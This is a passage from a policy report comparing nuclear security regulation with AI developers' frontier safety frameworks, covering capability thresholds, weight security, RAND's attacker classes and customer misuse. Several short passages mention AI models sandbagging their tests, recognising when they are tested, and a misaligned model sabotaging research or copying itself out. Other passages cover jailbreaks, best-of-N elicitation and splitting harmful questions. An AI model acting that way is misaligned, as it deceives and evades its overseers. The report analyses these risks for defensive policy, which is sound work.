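The leak did no lasting damage because the inspectors rewrote the test. A shortage of expertise caused the leak, and nuclear regulators elsewhere may well have the same shortage. A government that needs help from the people being tested to write a realistic test will find it hard to keep the test secret.

### How far to trust a pass

Advance notice is the most obvious weakness of a mock attack. American plants knew weeks ahead when the attackers would come, and from 2027 the gap between the planning week and the exercise will grow from two weeks to three at the industry's request. Some notice is unavoidable because guards normally carry real weapons and could kill someone in a surprise exercise, and because the plant needs a second guard force to protect it during the exercise. The IAEA accepts this but says that the guards being tested should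 not know the scenario and should come from the normal rota. Many of the alleged practices at Y-12 would have broken one of these two rules.

Plants have weeks to prepare for these tests, so a pass shows only how well they can perform when ready. A plant that fails despite that preparation would probably fail on an ordinary night too. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, which is one reason to take the 1990s results seriously and to be a bit cautious about the recent ones.

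Exercises are also artificial in ways that can help either side. Referees stop the action for safety and decide what a simulated explosion has destroyed. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues that simulations and time-outs can skew the guards' performance. If an anomaly makes the outcome impossible to judge, the NRC calls the exercise indeterminate, though it called none indeterminate in 2025.

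The staff plan two changes to reduce this problem. They will evaluate a scoring system the industry is developing to limit how many of the design basis threat's abilities the attackers can use in one scenario. They will also stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unattended openings, and will look for weaknesses to those tactics in other inspections. The staff concede that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the whole threat, and that would be at least partly right. An opening that is hard to simulate may be just as useful to a real attacker, so the case for the change depends on how good the other inspections are, and the NRC is cutting those too.

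The small number of exercises is harder to defend. A sensor can go through dozens of trials in a day, but a power plant has faced two NRC-led mock attacks every three years. A plant with an effectiveness of 0.72 would win a single exercise more often than not. The NRC responds that its exercises are not a random sample, because inspectors aim them at weak points, and that plants also run their own exercises every year. This answer is reasonable, but the falling number of NRC-led exercises weakens it. The staff recommended keeping two exercises per inspection because a single exercise may end quickly or involve only one line of attack. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners chose one, plus an inspection of an exercise that the plant runs itself.

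The NRC's staff believe that rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective" has encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over the scenarios. The commissioners agreed to their proposal to drop both words and stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself, so that plants would concentrate on finding and fixing weaknesses. People probably do learn more from a test if failing it isn't penalized, and Y-12 shows what can happen when a contractor's fee depends on the result. But the annual report to Congress will no longer include formal outcomes, so it will be harder for anyone outside the NRC to count the ineffective exercises. Giving plants time to correct a failure before it counts against them might have kept most of the benefit without hiding the result.

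Who runs the test probably matters more than the wording. The mock attackers at American plants already come from two teams managed by the industry, one by its trade association and the other by two plant owners. The NRC relies on its inspectors and the military advisers to keep the teams honest, and until now it has written the scenarios itself and supplied standard laser gear. Plants may now write the scenarios, using targets and attack routes that the NRC picks, with its approval. After 2028, the NRC will only observe the plants' own exercises, and it also plans to move away from providing the attackers and the gear. Its staff had earlier found that the plants' own laser gear was not standardised enough for NRC-led exercises.

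This is close to what the industry proposed around 2000. Lyman considers the commissioners' decision legally dubious and notes that the staff had not offered it as an option. The industry argues that plants have had two decades of practice and know their own sites best. Both claims are true, but the guards at Y-12 also knew their site well, and the 2012 break-in happened despite the contractor's favourable assessments. Y-12 belongs to a different department, with different contracts, so its problems may not recur at power plants. But NRC staff reported in 2026 that their exercises still uncovered weaknesses that were hard to see in a plant's written plans, despite many previous inspections.

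The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw significant declines in performance. But the NRC is giving up both the formal ratings and the exercises it designed, so it is unclear how the staff would notice a decline in the guards' ability to stop an attack.

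## How do AI companies tie safeguards to capability, and can capability be graded like material?

A nuclear operator can work out the category of its material from the mass, the isotopes and a radiation reading. An AI developer has to decide which abilities are dangerous, how to test a model for them and what safeguards each one calls for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a frontier safety framework with their answers. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI.

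### What the three companies promise

The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Developers usually report a new model's ratings in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Most of the ratings below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a news report on the card for OpenAI's two newest models.

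| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | What the company does | Latest assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use one | "ASL-3" protections: classifiers that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, bug bounties, tighter security | Mythos 5.1 meets it (September 2026) |
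| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the few specialists who could develop one | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | Mythos 5.1 falls short, "with some uncertainty" |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Regular public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Risk low, no longer very low (September 2026) |
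| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Research into security against the strongest attackers, logging of all critical development work, outside review | Met on expectation (November 2026) |
| OpenAI: High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm through biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Tighter security, and safeguards before release | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in biology and chemistry, Astra in self-improvement (November 2026) |
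| OpenAI: Critical | Open new routes to severe harm in the same three areas | Safeguards during development as well | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in cybersecurity |
| Google: critical capability level | Pose a risk of severe harm unless Google adds mitigations | A recommended security level for the weights, and safeguards against misuse | Gemini 4 Argon assessed domain by domain (October 2026) |

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while other companies carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For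 a model that could help to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry protect the weights at roughly level 4 of RAND's five security levels, but Anthropic itself plans only to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. A nuclear operator would not get a licence to hold Category I plutonium without committing to the required protection.

OpenAI's two levels apply to all three of its areas. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it called for a halt to development until it had. It soon had to settle the matter, because it rated a model Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra can find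 unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Google attaches a recommended security level to each of its critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added a security level called 2+ and a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

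The three companies define biological danger similarly, but they disagree about cybersecurity. OpenAI has a Critical rating for it, whereas Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic still blocks many cybersecurity requests to its general-release model, so some of its safeguards depend on capability but not on the policy's thresholds. States that follow the IAEA's recommendations all use the same thresholds for plutonium. AI companies have no shared table, so an outsider cannot tell from the labels alone which of two companies has the more dangerous model.

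Weight security and misuse safeguards also need to be graded separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A thief who copied the weights of either product would get the same model. Weight security therefore has to match what the model could do without safeguards, while misuse safeguards can vary with the customer.

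### Measuring ability

An operator with 4 kg of uranium-235 knows that the amount is 1 kg below the Category I threshold. A developer can only infer a model's ability from tests, which are better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. A model that designs a working cyberattack clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have known how to bring it out.

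Suppose a model solves a hard task on 20% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once would probably record a failure, but an attacker who lets it try ten times and can recognise a correct answer would succeed 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. This technique is called best-of-N. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

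The first version of Anthropic's policy tried to allow for such errors with a safety margin. Tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict the size of the margin. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, since the best ones changed too often, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

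Models may also perform differently when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two such limitations: models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about dishonest operators, but plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

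Evaluators remove one source of error by testing models with the safeguards off. OpenAI tests a version of its model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, called for tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. Testing this way avoids the same circular reasoning as the IAEA's rule for grading sabotage targets. It also matters for weight security, because someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing.

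How much a model helps depends on who is using it, whereas the radiation a wrecked reactor would release can be estimated without knowing who wrecked it. Anthropic assumes different users in its two weapons thresholds, a person with basic training for known weapons and a well-resourced team for new ones. A model's rating can therefore be wrong because the evaluators assumed the wrong user.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the least like anything an inspector could assay. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, if progress normally brings a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would bring two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with both the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much and the rate it would expect without AI's help.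 Nobody can observe that second rate, and someone also has to judge whether the speedup came from automation or simply from more staff and chips.

Anthropic worded this threshold in three ways between February and July 2026. The April wording clarified that it referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. The July wording excluded cases where AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed level or slowed. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The main nuclear thresholds, by contrast, have stood for decades.

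### Acting before the answer is clear

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. It had clearly ruled out that every earlier model had reached its threshold for help with weapons, but it could not do so for Opus 4. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional.

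This rule makes uncertainty a reason for more protection. A rule that required proof of danger would have favoured companies with weak tests, which detect fewer dangerous abilities.

Other companies have acted early too. OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, although it did not yet have enough evidence to say that it did. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that, as part of its normal development, it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

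The approach becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

By November the company's judgement rested mainly on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, dated 10 November, in which the company said it had met the threshold for AI research because of the models it expected to build and how fast it was progressing overall, not because of anything its current models had done. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner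 points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a companion assessment, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public can therefore see that METR and Anthropic read the data differently but can't check which was right.

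An AI company can treat a capability threshold as met because it expects to reach it. Nuclear regulation has no real equivalent, since regulators classify material that exists. Acting on expectation gives the company time to prepare, which matters because some of the planned safeguards, such as new methods of keeping out the best-resourced attackers, are still research projects. But it also leaves some duties unclear. Anthropic promises an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for AI research. If the company treats that threshold as met but says its newest model has not crossed it, it is hard to tell whether the promise has taken effect.

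On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The measures Anthropic lists for its thresholds do not include such a pause, although in its policy the company promises delays in a few situations that depend on competitors and remains free to pause in others. Its strongest step so far therefore came more from its leaders' discretion than from the graded scheme.

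If a company applies stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model needs them, nearly all its new models will eventually have them, and the tier will no longer distinguish one model from another. This has already happened in part at OpenAI, which rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, so only their self-improvement ratings differ. Once a tier covers nearly every new model, companies would need to add a higher one with matching safeguards, or the scheme would amount to a single standard for all new models.

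### Theft that leaves nothing missing

An inventory check can reveal missing plutonium but not the theft of a model's weights, because copying leaves the original files in place. The useful records for detecting such theft are those of who opened the files and how much data left the network.

This makes the time needed to copy the weights very important. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send them out in about 27 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 44 hours. A security team that needs an hour to assess an alarm and cut the connection would be too late to stop the first theft but would have plenty of time to stop the second. Like a thicker vault door, the limit is useful only if an alarm goes off early in the attempt. It need not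 disrupt the business, because the text a model sends to customers takes up far less space than its weights.

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic as part of its ASL-3 protections. Its earlier plans for that level also included planting fake weights to expose anyone who accessed them. A thief might still evade the traffic limits by compressing the real weights, sending them in pieces over several weeks or carrying them out on a disk.

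After a model is stolen, its developer can do little except limit the damage, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. If the model is good at cyberattacks, this could mean warning the owners of vulnerable systems and fixing the flaws quickly.

Because a stolen model cannot be recovered, the timing of protection also matters. The model can become more dangerous after the theft, because the thief can give it better tools, train it further or learn new ways to bring out its abilities. Used nuclear fuel can also move up a category as its radioactivity fades, but its operator still has the fuel and can add guards, whereas a developer cannot add protection to a stolen copy. It therefore makes sense to secure the weights for what a model might be able to do over the next year or two, not only for what it did in this month's tests. The case for acting before a threshold is confirmed is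 stronger for weight security than for misuse safeguards, which a company can tighten for all its customers at any time.

### Why one copy is enough

The nuclear table depends heavily on mass, but stealing one complete copy of a model is as useful to a thief as stealing a thousand, because the thief can copy it.

Plutonium moves through three categories as the quantity grows. A scale for AI models loses most of these small steps because a developer either has a model with a dangerous ability or does not, and holding fewer copies does not earn it a lower tier. Extra copies don't raise the tier either, but they do make the model harder to protect. Each server that runs the model needs the weights, so a company that serves customers from twenty data centres has more places to defend than one that uses two.

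Quantity matters again once the thief starts running copies of the model. One copy on a few chips could coach somebody through making a known weapon. Doubling the pace of AI research would probably take a great many copies running at once, which only a state or a large company could afford, so a stolen research model is much more dangerous if one of them has it than if a small group does. The nuclear table doesn't distinguish between thieves in this way, because 5 kg of uranium-235 is about as useful to a small group as to a large one, provided that both can build the bomb.

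A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the answers go to paying customers. Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its second safety level in 2024, reasoning that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it, but said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

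### A danger that changes

A model's danger depends on other models and on how well its potential victims can defend themselves, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is the same however much plutonium other people have. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, attackers gain a lot at first, but less once the software's makers have used similar models to find and fix those flaws. The danger can also grow while the model stays the same, for example if somebody builds a laboratory robot that it can operate.

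Companies have partly addressed the problem of a shifting baseline by choosing a fixed one. When Anthropic asks whether a model could replace rare specialists in developing new weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for known biological threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline stops the standard from slipping a little with every release, because a company cannot claim that its new model adds nothing beyond last month's. But the rating gradually becomes a worse guide to the extra harm one more model would cause, since people in 2026 already have far better help than they had in 2021 or 2023.

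OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for the risk that rivals' models already pose when deciding about their own. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions in OpenAI's framework include acknowledging the change publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic may argue in a risk report that its own models add little to the risk from other models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints most of the board.

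A nuclear regulator would not let a site relax its protection of 2 kg of plutonium because thieves had already stolen 2 kg from another site, since the second 2 kg could make a second bomb. The argument for relaxing protection has more force for AI, because one copy of a model is enough. If anybody can download a model that is just as good at helping with weapons, keeping thieves away from another one achieves very little. But two models are rarely equal in every dangerous respect, and the company making the comparison profits from the answer. If each company cites the others, protection can fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its own policy.

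The nuclear scheme's table grades material by its usefulness to a bomb maker, which is stable, and a separate threat assessment covers what changes. AI thresholds combine the two, which helps to explain why companies keep rewriting them. It would probably be cleaner to rate a model's abilities against a fixed baseline and to cover rival models, new tools and better defences in a separate assessment with a review date. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards would then have to point to a change in the assessment, and could not simply redefine the ability.

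### The case for a rough grade

Supporters of capability thresholds can fairly reply that the nuclear table is less scientific than it looks. Its treatment of chemical form, uranium enriched to 19% and radioactive fuel rests on judgements, some probably wrong. Yet following the table still puts armed guards around plutonium rather than natural uranium, which is most of what the table is for.

Rough tiers can guide the protection of AI models, as they do for nuclear material. Ranking models by capability is much easier than measuring their capability exactly, particularly within one company, where the newest large model is usually the most capable. A developer doesn't need to know exactly how far Claude Mythos 5.1 is above the threshold for known weapons to see that it needs more protection than a small model from 2023. As with nuclear material, the arguments are about cases close to a boundary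 between tiers.

A single ranking would be too simple, though. Anthropic noted in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, is rated Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. Misuse safeguards can follow these ratings area by area, but security for the model's weights should follow whichever rating calls for the strongest protection, because a thief who steals them gets every ability at once.

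A wrong rating also has different consequences for the two kinds of safeguard. Too much weight security costs the company money and slows its researchers' work, while overly strict misuse safeguards affect legitimate customers. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests about cybersecurity, which the company accepted to get a wider safety margin while it works on making the classifiers more accurate. It is therefore reasonable to round a doubtful rating up when securing the weights, and to be more careful about doing so when deciding what customers may ask.

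The weakest part of the comparison is who does the rating. Inspectors can check an operator's plutonium figure with their own instruments, whereas an AI developer chooses the tests for its model, runs most of them, interprets the results and sets the threshold. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy, arguing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

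## What adversary are AI safeguards designed to stop?

Nuclear operators design their protection to stop an attacker that the state has described. No state gives AI companies such a description, so each company decides for itself whom to keep out. The closest thing to a shared description is the five classes of attacker that RAND's 2024 report uses to define its security levels. Those classes cover only the theft of a model's weights, and there is no shared description of customers who misuse a model.

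### RAND's five classes of attacker

For each level, RAND names a class of attacker and lists benchmark measures it thinks a company would need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of research ideas, reprints the classes in full. The figures describe roughly the strongest operation in each class.

| Level | Attackers | Time and budget | What they start with | Some of the benchmark measures |
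|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days, $1,000 | Nothing | Multifactor login, a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months, $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or the insider's access | Restricted software for reaching the weights, an insider threat programme |
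| 4 | 100 specialists, including spies | A year, $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | State access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

To choose the measures, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get access to a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it was meant to stop. The raters generally assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, much as the IAEA asks states to ignore a site's existing defences.

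RAND's classes are less detailed than a design basis threat because they put every attacker on one scale. A disloyal employee may have no money or hacking skill but a great deal of access. RAND puts insiders in class 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, although the two require partly different measures. A company can therefore reach level 2 without planning for insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The IAEA's form has a separate entry for insiders, so a state has to consider them even if outside attackers are weak.

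RAND's ratings also describe a single operation, and the most capable states can mount a class 4 operation more than 100 times a year. If a company's defences stop 95% of such attempts, a state that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Nuclear planners can often ignore the number of attacks because a failed raid on a vault is hard to repeat, but a failed hack may set the attacker back very little.

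RAND also leaves open which level a given model needs. The company decides that, whereas the state decides for a nuclear site.

### Work on the highest levels

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Since then, much of the work on securing weights has been about how to reach that level.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* a year later (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is meant to let AI companies reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the draft doesn't commit their employers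 to anything.

Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside that network, with physical limits on how much data could leave. Staff would move anything larger on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this would make it impossible to train a model across several distant sites. They expect the first user to be a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more of a model's value from internal use, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from customers.

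The draft also counts a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. The nuclear form has no entry for this threat, since nuclear material can't help someone steal it. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, but the first draft has no measures specifically for it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than its 2024 report. It presents a design for level 5 centres that could be built today with proven technologies, including one-way data links. The new design protects only trained models while they run, which is probably easier than protecting a company's whole research operation, where many people need to change the models.

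Governments have started to write standards too. The agenda for a July workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), published in August by the law firm Wiley, describes NIST's first draft of guidance on securing AI data centres. The guidance only makes recommendations and does not require companies to defeat a particular attacker.

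### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic has described the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop in the most detail. The table uses the wording of its 2025 policy for ASL-3, whose protections Anthropic still applies. Google's entries are based on the security levels it recommended in 2025. Google took those levels from RAND, so the attackers listed are the ones in RAND's definitions.

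| Framework | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Criminal and activist hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and employees with access to systems that process the weights |
| Google, models that greatly help with cyberattacks | A capable professional hacker (RAND's level 2) | Crime syndicates, insiders and targeted state operations |
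| Google, models that could automate AI research | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies (RAND's level 4) | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |
| OpenAI, High | No named class. The company keeps its own threat model and lists kinds of control | Not stated |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names highly capable states and sophisticated insiders as the main threats to the data centres that train frontier models. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes most attackers in both groups from the threats it is designed to stop.

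Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its policy covered on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Until then, the policy had covered employees unless they were working for a state that targeted the company. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk from amateurs making known weapons, and that the danger of a model doing entry-level AI research did not depend on theft.

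An amateur who wants help with a known weapon will probably sign up as a customer rather than bribe an engineer. But a thief may steal a model for its commercial value and later leak it, which would give the amateur a copy with no safeguards. Outside hackers also often take over employees' accounts. RAND points out that measures against insiders also protect a company against people impersonating them, so a company that stops defending against insiders may find it harder to stop the criminal groups it still promises to stop.

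A state may also narrow a design basis threat, even because of cost, but it does so as a separate step and keeps the main responsibility for whatever the operator no longer has to defeat. Anthropic decided which adversaries its safeguards had to stop, changed that decision and judged its own compliance. Its stated reasons concerned harm, not cost, and may well have been its real ones. The timing still looks bad, as it did when the NRC removed some weapons from the American design basis threat after the industry objected. More importantly, nobody took over responsibility for the insiders Anthropic excluded.

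### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's account, OpenAI staff found a device plugged into the back of a television on about 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say the engineer entered the room without permission on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. They also say security staff found a similar device in a bag the engineer had left elsewhere that day.

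The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

If the accusation is true, the case shows a gap in protection designed around weights. Weights can take up terabytes, so surveillance is usually only one step in stealing them, but a microphone alone can capture an idea from one spoken sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about human sources when they considered the theft of research ideas.

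The case also shows how hard it is to tell who is behind an insider. Prosecutors alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's family (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026)). The defence said the official was a relative by marriage (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's). The only charge is intercepting oral communications. In a motion that won the engineer's release on bond, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation was over.

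Federal investigators with search powers had apparently not settled the question after six weeks, and a company's security team can't settle it while the device is still behind the television. So a policy that covers disgruntled employees but excludes employees working for a state relies on a distinction the company can't make in practice. The NRC's approach seems better here because it defines attackers by what they can do, not by who sponsors them. Anthropic's exclusion of employees with access to the weights at least meets that standard, since the company knows who has access, but its exclusion of insiders working for a state does not.

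### When the adversary is a customer

RAND's 2024 report excludes misuse by customers from its scope, and its measures of hacking ability are of little use for assessing people who already have permission to use the model.

AI companies describe the adversary mainly by scientific skill. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes someone with basic technical training and OpenAI assumes a novice. These descriptions help a company decide whether a model is dangerous, but they are less useful for deciding how strong its safeguards should be. That depends on how good the adversary is at getting past refusals, how long they will keep trying and how much they can spend. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for evidence that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" would be very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but it didn't quantify "realistic".

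Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan requires ten dangerous answers and a classifier lets through 5% of the requests for them. An attacker needs about 20 attempts per answer, or 200 in all, of which 190 fail. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker needs about 38 accounts. The safeguard will probably stop a student with one credit card and a weekend, but it may not stop three people who know no more biology than the student but have a few thousand dollars and three months.

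Skill in biology and skill in getting past safeguards can also come from different people. An attacker can copy a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusals) from a website or buy one from an expert. A company that plans for attackers who are novices in biology should therefore not assume that they will be limited to a novice's jailbreaks.

### An illustrative threat for one tier

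The table below is an illustration that no company or government uses. It adapts the IAEA's example table to an AI model that can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It replaces the IAEA's columns for armed and unarmed attackers with columns for weight theft and misuse, and omits the entries on guns and explosives.

| Entry | Weight theft | Misuse |
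|---|---|---|
| Aim | Copy the complete weights | Get enough help to make a known weapon |
| Number | Up to 10 outsiders | Up to 3 people |
| Funding | Up to $1 million | Up to $20,000 |
| Persistence | Six months, with repeated attempts | Three months, retrying blocked requests |
| Insider | One active, non-violent employee with access to systems that process the weights, whoever the employee works for | None |
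| Tactics | Stealth; can combine a cyberattack with bribery or a planted device | Splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts; posing as a researcher |
| Planning skills | Knows the network's layout and who has access | Learns by trial and error what the safeguards block |
| Willing to kill | No | Yes, with the finished weapon |
| Route | Internet, offices, suppliers or data centres | Public app, paid programming interface or stolen customer accounts |
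| Expertise | Can find and use individual unknown software flaws | Basic laboratory training; can use published jailbreaks and buy a few new ones |
| Tools | Own malware and another company's AI model | Automated requests, up to 40 accounts, and a freely available model to reword questions |
| Supply chain | Can compromise one software supplier | No influence |
| Beyond the line | State operations with 100 or more people | State weapons programmes |

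The theft column is based on RAND's class 3, with the outsiders and the insider working together because the IAEA asks for scenarios in which they cooperate. The budget, time and number of accounts in the misuse column are invented. A government or company would have to replace them with figures based on evidence from investigations and banned accounts. If it thought an entry would be too expensive to defend against, it could lower the figure and record why.

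Publishing the whole table would be a mistake, since an attacker could plan to exceed its limits, for example by buying 41 accounts. Keeping the numbers secret, as the NRC does, could work for AI if someone outside the company also saw them.

### Who answers for stronger attackers?

An AI company that leaves state attackers out of its framework divides responsibility much as the IAEA's guidance and American reactor law do, but no government has agreed to defend the company against those attackers.

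The best argument for a government role is that companies lack some of the necessary tools. For example, they can't check an applicant's references against an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough at level 5. Their draft has five grades of staff clearance, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of the government's system. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that some measures at the top two levels might need government help.

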